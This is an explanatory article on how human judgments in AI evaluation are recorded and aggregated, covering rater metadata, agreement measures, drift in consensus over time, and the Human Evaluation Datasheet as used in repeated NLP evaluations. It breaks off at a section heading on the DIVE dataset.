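# Documenting human judgments in AI evaluation and tracking how their consensus changes

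## What a human judgment records and what consensus means

Many evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on human judgments. People pick the better of two answers, decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, or check that a test question has a correct answer. Developers use these judgments to train systems and measure progress. Documenting a judgment means recording it along with the facts another person would need to interpret it: who made it, what they judged, when, and under which instructions. These facts become important when two evaluations of the same thing disagree. If the evaluations took place two years apart, for example, opinion may have changed, but the second may also have used different people or a reworded question, or the results may differ by chance.

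An *item* is the thing being judged, such as a model's answer, a pair of answers or a test question. A *rater* is a person who judges items, also called an annotator, evaluator or assessor in research papers. A *judgment* is one rater's verdict on one item at one time. A *label* is the value given to an item, either by one rater or by combining several judgments. *Guidelines* are the written instructions for judging items, and *metadata* are recorded facts about a judgment or a dataset. *Consensus* is the label, or the spread of labels, that a stated group of raters supports in a stated period under stated instructions. A claim such as "people consider this reply harmful" is therefore incomplete without the group, the date and the question they were asked.

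### From one judgment to a majority label

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had raters judge the chatbot's last reply in 350 short conversations where a person had tried to provoke an unsafe answer. Each rater answered 16 safety questions per conversation, on harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, with "No", "Yes" or "Unsure". A single "Yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so a rater who objected to medical advice and a rater who objected to a product endorsement gave the same overall verdict.

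The next step, reducing many raters' verdicts to one label, discards far more information. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 who had each judged every conversation. Under a majority vote, a reply that 53 of them thought safe gets the same label as one that all 104 thought safe. The "Unsure" verdicts, about 6% of the total, are also lost. A safety expert also labeled each conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. In 30%, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe; the reverse happened in 4%. Someone with only the majority labels could not tell whether those 30% were near-ties or cases where almost nobody shared the expert's concern.

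Majority labels can also repeatedly misrepresent the same raters. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares each rater's labels with the majority labels on the items that rater had seen. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 raters agreed with the majority only slightly more than chance would predict, and so did about a third of the more than 1,000 raters on a sentiment task. This comparison alone cannot distinguish careless raters from those who consistently hold a minority view, but finding the pattern requires the individual labels.

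### Four levels of metadata

A judgment can be documented at four levels: the item, the judgment itself, the rater and the process. DICES is a good test case because it is unusually well documented. The table draws on TensorFlow's published list of data fields for the 350 conversations. TensorFlow is a software library for machine learning.

| Level | Facts worth keeping | Present in DICES | Absent from the field list |
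|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Text, version, source | Identifier, earlier turns, final reply, topic, severity, an expert's label and reasons | Version of the chatbot |
| Judgment | Time, raw answer, reason | Answer to every question, timestamp, time taken | The rater's reasons in free text |
| Rater | Pseudonymous identifier, expertise, background | Identifier, age group, gender, race, education | Relevant expertise |
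| Process | Guidelines version, interface, payment, adjudication | Which of three collection periods | Guidelines version, interface version, payment |

Each entry makes some later check possible. The time taken, for instance, helped Aroyo and colleagues spot inattentive raters. The median was 120 seconds per conversation, and they looked for people who often finished in a fraction of that. The rater identifier, a code used in place of a name, lets an analyst follow one person's verdicts across items and dates. Background details carry a privacy risk, since a combination of age, race and education may identify somebody in a small pool. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point to this trade-off between rich data and privacy. They recommend documenting how the researchers selected raters, how many items each rater labeled, and which raters the researchers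 filtered out. The number of items per rater matters because a few people can supply most of a crowdsourced dataset.

Facts about how labels were made seem dull during a project because everyone involved knows them. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a documentation framework for crowdsourced labels, includes a question that outsiders could hardly answer: whether the instructions invited raters to draw on their own experience or told them to set it aside and apply a fixed policy. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of reporting practice in language research, distinguishes several forms of *adjudication*, the step that settles a disagreement and fixes the final label. They are majority vote, weighted voting, a ruling by an expert, a third annotator, discussion until the raters agree, and "soft" labels that keep the whole spread of judgments. The same raw judgments can yield different final labels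 depending on the method.

For a project that ran once, it may be enough to describe the process in an accompanying paper. When collection lasts for years or resumes later, the guidelines version needs to be recorded with each judgment, because otherwise nobody can tell which judgments came before a rewording. A *provenance record* lists a label's inputs, the steps that produced it, and the people or software responsible. A dated sequence of these records forms an *audit trail*, which an outsider can use to reconstruct an earlier state of the data.

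### Label distributions and agreement

The simplest way to keep more than the majority is to keep the *label distribution*, the share of raters who chose each possible label. Two measures summarize it. *Entropy* expresses how evenly the raters split:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share for each label and the sum runs over all labels. With two labels, entropy is 0 bits when everybody agrees and 1 bit at an even split. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* expresses how far apart two distributions are. To obtain it, an analyst averages the two distributions, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the mean of the two separate entropies. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no label in common. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, lists it among the measures that researchers use to compare a model's output with the full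 spread of human labels.

*Agreement between raters* is a property of a whole set of items. The raw figure is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label, but two people who both answer "harmless" nearly every time will agree often without reading anything. Most agreement statistics therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

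A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains how the main agreement coefficients differ. Cohen's kappa applies to exactly two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Fleiss' kappa applies to larger panels with the same number of judgments per item. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement and also works with missing judgments and ordered scales.

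Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how AI evaluation papers report reliability, found five papers that gave only raw agreement. One of them reported 95.9% agreement on whether web agents had succeeded or failed. If each rater marked half the attempts as successes, expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.92. If each marked 95% as failures, expected agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.57. A reader who does not know the share of failures cannot tell which kappa is closer to the truth. Kappa can also mislead, because when one label is very common it may be low even though raters rarely differ. James therefore advises against fixed cut-offs such as "above 0.6 is substantial" and asks for confidence intervals and a description of the raters.

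Agreement between raters also differs from *self-consistency*, which is how often one rater gives an item the same label when labeling it again. A rater can be perfectly self-consistent and still disagree with everyone else. *Measurement Without Validity* lists four papers that reported repeated runs of one AI model with a statistic meant for different raters.

### When the majority flips

Suppose 10 raters judge a chatbot's reply in 2024 and 7 call it harmful. In 2026, another 10 judge the same reply under the same guidelines, and 4 call it harmful. The majority label changes from "harmful" to "not harmful", which looks like a complete reversal in a table that holds only majority labels.

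The change looks smaller when measured on the distributions. Entropy rises from 0.88 to 0.97 bits, because 4 against 6 is closer to an even split than 7 against 3. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.07 bits, near the bottom of its range. Entropy ignores the direction of a change. If the count had fallen from 7 to 3, the split would have reversed, but entropy would have stayed at 0.88.

Neither measure takes account of the number of raters. For that, an analyst can use a two-proportion test, which divides the difference between the two shares by the difference that random sampling would typically produce:

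z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two years, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters, and p is the share in both years together, 0.55. This gives z ≈ 1.35. By convention, researchers look for a z above about 1.96 or below about −1.96, which chance alone would produce one time in twenty. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as this one about 18% of the time, or 37% by Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, so the flip is weak evidence of change. With 100 raters in each year and the same shares, 70% and 40%, entropy and divergence would stay the same, but z would rise to about 4.3, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly once in 50,000 tries.

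When panels are small, a flipped majority is weak evidence that opinion has changed. If 55% of a large population considers the reply harmful in both years, two independent panels of 10 will still return opposite majorities about 26% of the time. In a dataset with 1,000 such replies, about 260 would flip.

The test assumes that the two panels are separate random samples. If the same 10 people came back in 2026, the analyst should compare each person's two answers, which requires rater identifiers. A drop from 7 "harmful" judgments to 4 could mean that three people switched from "harmful" to "not harmful" and nobody else changed. It could also mean that five people switched that way and two switched the other way. In the second case, seven of the ten raters changed their answers, and low self-consistency becomes a better explanation than a shift in opinion.

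### Why a consensus can move

When a difference is too large to be due to chance, four kinds of explanation remain, and more than one may apply. *Drift* means any systematic change in judgments over time.

**The item's meaning or the facts changed.** An item's meaning can change while its text stays the same. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain. A rater who found a sentence with that word harmless before the change and a rater who finds it insulting now may both be right. The old sense often survives beside the new one. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) compiles 19 English words with both a neutral and a derogatory sense, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", so a rater also needs the surrounding conversation to know which sense applies. Facts change too, so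 a reply that correctly named a head of government in 2024 may be wrong by 2026.

Benchmarks have the same problem, because their labels reflect judgments that raters made at a particular time. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most became worse at recognizing hateful posts from the later years. They then compared the models' ranking on these dated posts with their ranking on four undated hate-speech benchmarks. The correlations were mostly negative, but all of the confidence intervals include zero, so the safer reading is that a good score on the undated benchmarks did not predict a good score over time. They also did not try to separate changes in meaning from changes in topic.

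**The same raters changed.** People learn, tire and revise their opinions. They may also shift their standard without noticing, because the mix of items they see has changed. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake-ID detection, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which participants sorted dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, as a chatbot improves and clearly harmful replies disappear, safety raters may start to flag milder ones. However, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of medical image reading, reports that rarity more often makes people reluctant to report a target, and that the direction of the shift can depend on whether they receive feedback on each answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, have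 also become harsher on models that did not change.

The usual way to check whether the standard has changed is to have raters judge the same unchanged item, called an *anchor item*, again in later periods. If their verdicts on anchor items change, the standard has probably changed too. A sentence about gammon would make a poor anchor because its meaning changes over time.

**The pool of raters changed.** Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another consider the reply harmful. If the first group supplies three quarters of the raters in 2024 and none in 2026, the expected share falls from 70% to 40% even though nobody has changed their mind. Groups do sometimes differ in their safety ratings, and workers on crowdsourcing platforms are not representative of the public. The drop will look like a change of opinion unless the analyst has background data on the raters and reweights the two years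 to the same mix.

**The guidelines or the interface changed.** Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested the effect of screen layout alone. They gave 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language to 917 raters, randomly assigned to five layouts. One layout put both questions on a single screen. Others split them across two screens, or had raters answer one question for all their tweets before starting on the other. The share of judgments labelling a tweet as hate speech ranged from 26.8% with the single screen to 33.5% when raters answered the hate-speech question for all their tweets first. Because the assignment was random, differences between the raters are unlikely to explain the gap. A project that redesigned its screen between two years could therefore report a rise of almost seven percentage points in hate speech on identical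 tweets.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, three times each. Repeated runs of one design matched closely, with a median kappa of 0.91, but between designs the median fell to 0.76. Repeating the task under a single design would therefore not reveal how much the labels depend on it. The measured share of offensive or hateful tweets had a standard deviation across designs of about 5.6 percentage points for the models, compared with roughly 3 points across the five human layouts. Recording the task design is therefore more important when models replace human labelers.

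### Error to remove or information to keep

How much of this detail is worth storing depends partly on whether disagreement reflects error or real differences of opinion. Plank divides the methods for handling it into those that resolve it, by taking a majority vote or dropping items on which raters differ, and those that keep the variation and let models learn from it. Resolving disagreement makes sense when some raters click at random, or when a question has an answer that a majority will usually find, such as whether "learn" is a verb. But careful people who understand the question can still differ on whether a comment is toxic, and a vote then shows only which view was more common among the raters. Even tasks that seem factual can produce disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of image labels in which people differed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

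Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) put both positions into one statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. The traditional version assumes each item has a single true label and treats the item's difficulty, a rater's stable tendencies, and momentary lapses as sources of error. The extended version gives each rater their own truth for each item, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is the shared reading of item j and δᵢⱼ is rater i's lasting departure from it. Two raters who always differ over whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive have different values of δ, while a rater who calls it offensive on Monday but not on Tuesday is just inconsistent.

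Researchers need repeated judgments to tell these apart. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, gave reasons, and reviewed the pooled labels and reasons two months later. Differences between items explained most of the variation when an error meant a departure from the consensus, but differences between raters explained nearly all of it when an error meant a label the rater later rejected. Four raters are too few to generalize from, but the result shows that whether errors appear to come from the items or the raters can depend on how error is defined.

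*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement over safety labels. Some raters misunderstand the task, and better training helps. Some disagreement comes from vague rules, which the evaluator can rewrite. The rest comes from different values, and someone has to decide whose view should count. A majority vote treats all three alike. These sources can overlap, since clarifying a vague rule about offensive language often means choosing between values.

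Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and treat preserving differing views as an end in itself (in German, "Selbstzweck"). They cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Major public preference datasets nevertheless keep a single label per example. Even for readers who don't share the paper's view of pluralism, there is a practical reason to keep individual judgments, since researchers can compute a majority from them later but can't recover them from the majority. When a single decision is required, Xu and colleagues suggest the example of a court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it.

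## The Human Evaluation Datasheet and attempts to repeat published evaluations

A direct way to check an evaluation is to repeat it with new raters, which is only possible if the first team wrote down what it did. Research papers often omit much of this information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* measures how much is missing from papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for human language. Maria Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They define a task as a job in which people label, rate or compare the same items under the same instructions, so a paper may contain several.

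Papers stated where the raters came from for 90.4% of tasks, what expertise the work involved for 86.5%, and how many items the raters judged for 86.0%. They much less often gave details that would help a reader decide whether to trust the labels. They released usable guidelines for 34.1% of tasks, stated the raters' language proficiency for 24.0%, and described some form of training for 18.7%.

The figure for expertise overstates how often papers reported it, because it includes 1,061 tasks that the language model classed as needing no special knowledge, such as judging whether a headline is attractive. For the remaining 1,606 tasks, papers stated the raters' expertise 78% of the time. The figure for training understates reporting, because a paper that said its raters had no training counts the same as one that never mentioned training.

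To compare papers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculate a "Reportage Score" for each task:

score = applicable details reported / all applicable details

Ten details, including recruitment, training, guidelines and pay, apply to every task. Agreement between raters applies only if more than one person judged each item, and five background details, such as age and nationality, apply only to subjective or social topics such as hate speech. A paper that gives 6 of 12 applicable details scores 0.5. All details have equal weight, so leaving out the guidelines lowers a paper's score no more than leaving out the raters' education, although the guidelines matter far more to someone repeating the work.

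### Why evaluations come with less detail than datasets

Papers have higher reporting scores when people label data for a new dataset than when people judge a model's output, and this gap persists throughout the eight years. Evaluation papers more often omit recruitment, pay, training and quality control. In a statistical model that included both the purpose of the task and the year of publication, purpose was a much better predictor of whether a paper described any quality control.

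Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not test what causes the gap, but incentives probably play a part. The labels are the main contribution of a dataset paper, and future users will want to know where they came from. In a paper about a new model, the human ratings may fill a single table. Belz and Thomson observe in *HEDS 3.0* (2025) that such papers commonly give the number of raters and the qualities they judged, then go straight to the average ratings. Kunilovskaya and colleagues raise another possibility, that some researchers rate their own system's output and do not say so. This would matter because those raters have a stake in the result and may recognize which output is theirs.

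### What happened after the 2022 checklist

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs many of the field's conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. The checklist looks effective in a simple before-and-after comparison. The share of tasks with released guidelines rose from 20.1% in 2018–2021 to 39.8% in 2022–2025, and the share with some training described rose from 12.9% to 21.0%.

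However, reporting was already improving before 2022, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the years before a change, projects it forward and compares the projection with what happened. Scores rose steadily until 2021, rose modestly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than expected from the earlier trend. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement from the checklist.

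The slowdown does not show that the checklist did harm. The earlier trend is based on only four years, and a steep rise from a low starting point is hard to sustain. There was also no comparable group of conferences without a checklist. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits before the ACL version arrived. The slowdown is not simply due to model evaluations becoming much more common after 2022. These tend to have low scores and could have pulled down the average, but the scores for dataset work flattened at about the same time.

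The results for individual conferences can be read more favorably. Papers at EMNLP scored relatively well from the start, while those at ACL and NAACL began lower and caught up. The checklist may have helped make reporting more uniform, though much of the gap had closed before 2022.

These percentages should be read as approximate, partly because of how the researchers chose papers. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdsourcing", and papers that mention human raters there may also describe them better. The researchers compared these papers with a random sample of 3,000, of which 1,085 contained human annotation. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average difference was 5.2 percentage points. Individual differences ranged from 16 points lower to 18 points higher, in no consistent direction.

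The second is the extraction. The researchers checked the language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 72 tasks in 41 papers that people had coded and adjudicated. It matched the final human codes 79.9% of the time, while two people coding independently matched each other 79.2% of the time. The model did worse on the details that papers seem to report best, matching the human codes for only 53.1% of tasks on expertise and 59.4% on recruitment. The two human coders agreed on expertise for only 52.1% of tasks, which suggests that the papers themselves are vague. The test may also have been easier than the full extraction, because the researchers had dropped papers from it when they could not settle the number of tasks. Errors of this size might erase a difference of a few points between two details, but they would not erase the broad contrast between 90% for recruitment and 19% for training.

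### What stopped researchers from repeating evaluations

ReproHum, a project involving language-processing laboratories in several countries, shows how such omissions hinder attempts to repeat evaluations. The project aimed to have several laboratories repeat the same published evaluations to learn what makes a human evaluation reproducible. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 13% of the papers considered were suitable. A paper had to present few enough barriers to repetition, and the team had to be able to obtain enough information about it. The other 87% failed at least one of these requirements, so the figure does not separate missing information from other obstacles.

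Ehud Reiter, a member of the project, writes in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (2023) that most of the original researchers were unable or unwilling to provide detailed information about their experiments when asked. This is a reason to record such details at the time, since even willing researchers may lose the instructions or forget which raters they excluded.

After getting the details of the experiments it had selected for repetition, the team found flaws in all but one. These flaws had not been obvious enough in the published papers to rule the experiments out at the start. Repeating a flawed experiment faithfully would reproduce its flaws, but correcting them would make it a slightly different experiment.

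Researchers seldom list poor documentation among the weaknesses of their own work. *What Limits Us?* (2026), an analysis of the limitations stated in NLP papers, classed only 181 papers (1.13%) as reporting a reproducibility gap. That category also covers incomplete code and the risk that a company will change a model used in the study, so the share reporting poor documentation of human judgments must be smaller. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, also reviewed 257 papers on how to evaluate language systems and found that only about one in eleven dealt with reporting. They note that incomplete documentation makes human evaluations in particular harder to repeat.

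### What the datasheet asks

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a standard form for describing one evaluation experiment. Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz created it in 2021, and Belz and Thomson released version 3.0 in 2025 after using earlier versions in repetition studies. It has five parts:

1. **References and resources:** the paper, the experiment within it, any shared materials, and contact details.
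2. **Evaluated systems:** the task, the types of input and output, and the languages.
3. **Sample, raters and design:** how many outputs people judged, how the researchers chose them, who judged them and under what conditions.
4. **Quality criteria:** what raters judged and how, completed separately for each criterion, such as fluency or informativeness.
5. **Ethics:** committee approval, personal data and any impact assessment.

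The questions about raters cover their number, expertise, payment, recruitment and training. They also cover whether the researchers knew any raters beforehand and whether any researcher was a rater, which would reveal hidden self-evaluation. The number of raters excludes anyone whose work the researchers later discarded, and a separate question covers the rules for discarding work.

The fourth part is the most detailed because the same word can stand for different judgments. Two studies may both report "fluency" when one asked raters to count grammatical errors and the other asked which text read more smoothly. Researchers filling in the form therefore give the name and definition that raters saw, the exact question, the possible answers, and how they turned raw answers into scores. They also match the criterion to a standard list and classify it by whether it concerns a text's form, its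 content or both; whether raters judge the text by itself, against the system's input, or against outside knowledge; and whether they score one output at a time or compare several.

For each criterion, researchers use the form to report the method and score for both agreement between raters and raters' self-consistency, or to state that they did not measure them. An explicit "not assessed" is more useful than an omission, because a reader of an ordinary paper that doesn't mention self-consistency cannot tell whether the researchers never measured it or measured it and left it out.

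Version 2.0 covered in one question whether researchers had measured the two kinds of agreement, how, and with what result, so someone could answer only part of it. Version 3.0 has four separate questions. Belz and Thomson likewise split a general question about the "kind" of raters into four, on expertise, payment, acquaintance with the researchers, and participation by the researchers themselves. Questions about a single fact are harder to answer partially, and their answers are easier to compare across experiments, especially where the form offers fixed choices.

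Belz and Thomson describe three uses for the datasheet. The first is preregistration, in which researchers file their design before collecting data so that later changes are visible. If circumstances force a change, such as a smaller number of raters, they can update the form. The second is reporting, for which the online tool exports the answers as an appendix for the paper or as a structured file that software can compare with others. The third is repetition, in which a second team fills in the form for the original experiment and then builds its own experiment to match.

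### The cost of filling it in

Shimorina and Belz (2022) report in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* that users found most of the datasheet's first version straightforward, but completing it was still "a considerable overhead". Users struggled to classify quality criteria. They also had trouble with the question on statistical power (the chance that a sample of a given size will reveal a real difference) because few NLP researchers calculate it.

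Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that researchers can finish and publish an experiment without the form, and that most of the benefit goes to people who build on the work later. They write that researchers may always tend to avoid the effort unless a conference requires the form or colleagues expect it. They were preparing a shorter version that would halve the work, for settings that need less detail.

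Version 3.0 has 41 questions about the experiment and 21 for each quality criterion, up from 29 and 17 in 2022. An evaluation of three criteria therefore requires 104 answers instead of 80. This increase overstates the extra work, since many of the new entries are parts of old questions, and six are for names, affiliations and email addresses. The online tool can also reload a saved form.

Belz and Thomson answer the objection about effort by saying that the form takes substantially less work with each use, and that the gains in rigor, reliability and repeatability far outweigh that work. The first claim is plausible, because a laboratory that runs similar evaluations can reuse many answers. But they give no completion times for first-time or experienced users, which a conference would want before deciding whether to make the form compulsory. They present the second claim as their belief.

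Belz and Thomson also do not report whether two people describing the same experiment would fill in the datasheet the same way. Some answers require interpretation. In the results of the repetitions described below, the criterion "meaning preservation" from a single study appears as a judgment of form in one table and as a judgment of content in another. This may be a slip, but software that compares datasheets would treat it as a real difference between two experiments.

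### Working through one repeated evaluation

Researchers have used the datasheet most in ReproNLP, a series of coordinated events in which teams repeat published evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repetitions of six evaluations. The organizers had offered 21 evaluations and obtained detailed information about them from the original researchers. All eight teams belonged to ReproHum, and nobody accepted the invitation to repeat an evaluation of their own choice.

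Every team completed the datasheet, obtained ethical approval and sent any questions to the organizers, without contacting the original researchers or other teams. In an earlier round, the organizers had tried to match every detail of the original evaluations. They later decided this was unachievable and argued that a sound evaluation should withstand minor differences. When a detail was unclear, the laboratories proposed a solution, and every team repeating that experiment used the agreed version.

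One of the evaluations came from a 2022 paper by Yao and colleagues on software that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five people rated the readability of each question and answer from 1 to 5. The average for Yao's system was 4.71. When a team at the University of Twente repeated the experiment with five new raters, the average was 3.85.

To express how far apart such scores are, Belz and colleagues use a version of the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread of the scores by their average. The usual coefficient tends to make results look too consistent when there are only a few scores. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework that applies the same measure to methods for explaining automated decisions, gives the corrected formula:

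CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of scores, m is their average and s* is their standard deviation, adjusted for the small sample. The calculation for Yao's system goes as follows:

1. Subtract 1 from each score so that the scale starts at zero. The scores 4.71 and 3.85 become 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Take the average, which is 3.28.
3. Calculate the sample standard deviation. For two scores it is their difference divided by √2, so 0.86 / √2 ≈ 0.608.
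4. Divide by 0.798, the standard correction for a sample of two, which gives s* ≈ 0.762.
5. Multiply by 1 + 1/8 = 1.125 and divide by 3.28. The result is 0.261, or about 26%.

With only two scores, the corrections nearly cancel out, so the result is almost the same as the difference divided by the average, which is 0.86 / 3.28, or 26.2%. The first step has a larger effect. On the original scale, the same two scores would give about 20%, because the average would be higher but the difference would be the same.

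Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to about 30 medium, and higher values poor. They chose these bands after looking at the repetitions collected so far, so "medium" is relative to this field and does not guarantee that a score is accurate enough for a particular purpose.

By this measure the repetition was moderately successful, but both groups of raters ranked human-written questions first, Yao's system second and an older system third. The new raters were stricter with all three. The repetition therefore supports the claim that Yao's system is better than the older one.

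The repetition gives less support to a claim that the system is nearly as good as a person. The human-written questions led by 0.24 points in the original and by 0.53 in the repetition. Matching rankings are also weaker evidence when there are few systems to rank, since three systems in random order would match the original order one time in six.

The second panel of five may simply have been strict, so the lower score does not mean that readers became more demanding between the two experiments.

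### When rankings hold and when they fail

In the other repetitions, agreement ranges from near-perfect to almost none. The table gives the average coefficient for each evaluation and the number of system pairs that kept their order.

| Original evaluation | What raters did | Raters, original / repeated | Average CV* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Picked the most and least informative of four summaries | 7 / 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
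| Hosking and Lapata | Picked the paraphrase closer in meaning to the original | Unknown / 120 / 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6, twice |
| Yao and colleagues | Rated readability from 1 to 5 | 5 / 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues | Rated from 0 to 100 how well a rewrite kept the meaning | 6 / 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu and colleagues | Picked the better of two summaries | 4 / 4 / 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
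| August and colleagues | Said whether a scientific definition contained an error | 2 / 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Hosking and Lapata's evaluation and Gu's were each repeated by two teams, so their coefficients summarize three scores and are not strictly comparable with the rest.

A team at Tianjin University repeated Bai's evaluation and got the lowest coefficient in the series. All six pairs of systems kept their order, and the scores barely changed, with one system going from 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Four systems in random order would match the original order only one time in 24, so this is stronger evidence than the three out of three pairs that kept their order for Yao.

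The repetition of Reif's evaluation went much worse. It matched the original order for 6 of the 15 pairs of systems, while a random order would match about 7. Five of the nine failures involve one system, which only paraphrased the input. It came first in the original with 90.29 points and last in the repetition with 45.81. The other four failures involve systems that were at most 1.5 points apart on the original 100-point scale, including two that were tied. A small difference between panels is enough to swap systems that close together, and a tie has no order to preserve. The paraphrasing system's fall is too large to explain this way, and the published scores do not show what caused it.

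In the repeat of August's evaluation, the new raters hardly distinguished between the systems. When a definition counted as wrong only if both raters said so, the three systems' error rates were 16%, 33% and 67% in the original evaluation and 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat. When one rater's objection was enough, all three new rates were 78%. Each experiment had only two raters, so one unusual rater could have a large effect. The obvious next step would be to examine each rater's answers separately.

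Belz and colleagues also investigated conflicting results by giving the raters' instructions to language models and comparing the models' scores with those from the original experiment and its repeat. For August's evaluation, the models ranked the systems as the original raters had. For Reif's, the models' results fell between those of the two experiments. The researchers assume that a panel is more likely to be right if several models strongly agree with it, but they stress that the other panel may have done careful work and merely been unusual. The models may also miss the same things as one of the panels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from another group of people.

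One weakness of the coefficient is that it depends on the direction of the scale. In Gu's evaluation, the better summary received a 1 and the worse one a 2. One system had average ranks of 1.38, 1.27 and 1.49 in the three experiments, which gives a coefficient of 35, in the "poor" band. Reversing the scale would reduce the coefficient to about 22, which is "medium", without changing any judgment. The coefficient is large whenever the average is near the bottom of the scale, so it should be read together with the scores and rankings.

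This may also affect comparisons between kinds of task. Belz and colleagues collected 26 sets of repeated evaluations from 2023 to 2025, with average coefficients between 1 and 150. The two worst sets both asked raters to count things, redundancies in one and facts that contradicted the source in the other. In the second study, the coefficient was 85 for contradicted facts but only 12 when the same number of raters counted facts that the source supported. Counting by itself is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results. If contradicted facts were rare, their average count would be close to zero, and even a small disagreement would produce a large coefficient.

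More encouragingly, some design choices went with better repeatability. Every study with seven or more raters had a coefficient below 23, except the one on contradicted facts. Comparing outputs was somewhat more repeatable than scoring them one at a time, with average coefficients of 16 and 23 respectively. Seven of the nine studies with coefficients below 11 gave raters three possible answers or fewer. Of the three studies that asked about preserved meaning, the two that had raters compare outputs were far more repeatable than Reif's, which used a 100-point slider.

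These are associations among a small number of studies, and the features overlap. Hosking and Lapata's comparisons of meaning also used many more raters than Reif's six, so either feature could explain the better result. The sample is also selective because it leaves out the many papers for which ReproHum could not obtain enough information.

### Whether the datasheet improves evaluations

The search for such patterns depends on the datasheet. Researchers can compare 26 evaluations by number of raters, type of question and range of answers only if these facts were recorded in the same way for each. Shimorina and Belz report that the datasheet also helped in an earlier round, when organizers could see where an original and its repetition differed and teams could check that they had matched the important features.

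Nobody has run a trial to test whether filling in the form makes an evaluation more reproducible. The ReproNLP results cannot answer this because the teams used the form throughout, which leaves no comparison group. They do show that good documentation does not guarantee a stable result. Reif's evaluation and Bai's both had detailed descriptions and the same organizers, but one failed to reproduce while the other reproduced almost perfectly. In most cases the form also came too late to influence the original design, since ReproHum chose papers that were already published.

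A trial could randomly assign new evaluations to be planned with or without the form, then have a second laboratory repeat each one. It would need to measure both whether the second laboratory can run the experiment without asking for help and whether the results match. The form has an obvious advantage on the first outcome but could help with the second only indirectly, for instance if researchers recruited more raters after answering its question about statistical power.

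The repetitions also revealed missing data that a datasheet for a whole experiment does not supply. Reif and colleagues had published their scores only as a bar chart, so the team at Charles University in Prague estimated them by counting pixels. For some studies in which raters labeled pieces of text, Belz and colleagues could not calculate agreement between the original and repeated labels because they did not have all the original raters' individual answers. HEDS 3.0 asks for a link to the experiment's resources but accepts "No resources shared" as an answer, so a researcher can complete every field and still keep the individual judgments private.

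The form also has no questions about when the raters made their judgments or which version of the system they evaluated, both of which matter for tracking consensus over time. It describes the system by its task, inputs and outputs. If a team repeated an evaluation in 2030 and found lower scores, the form would help it match the instructions and the type of rater. But the team would need another source to find out how many years separated the two sets of judgments, or whether both groups had seen output from the same version of a model.

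## The DIVE dataset: safety ratings kept by rater and group

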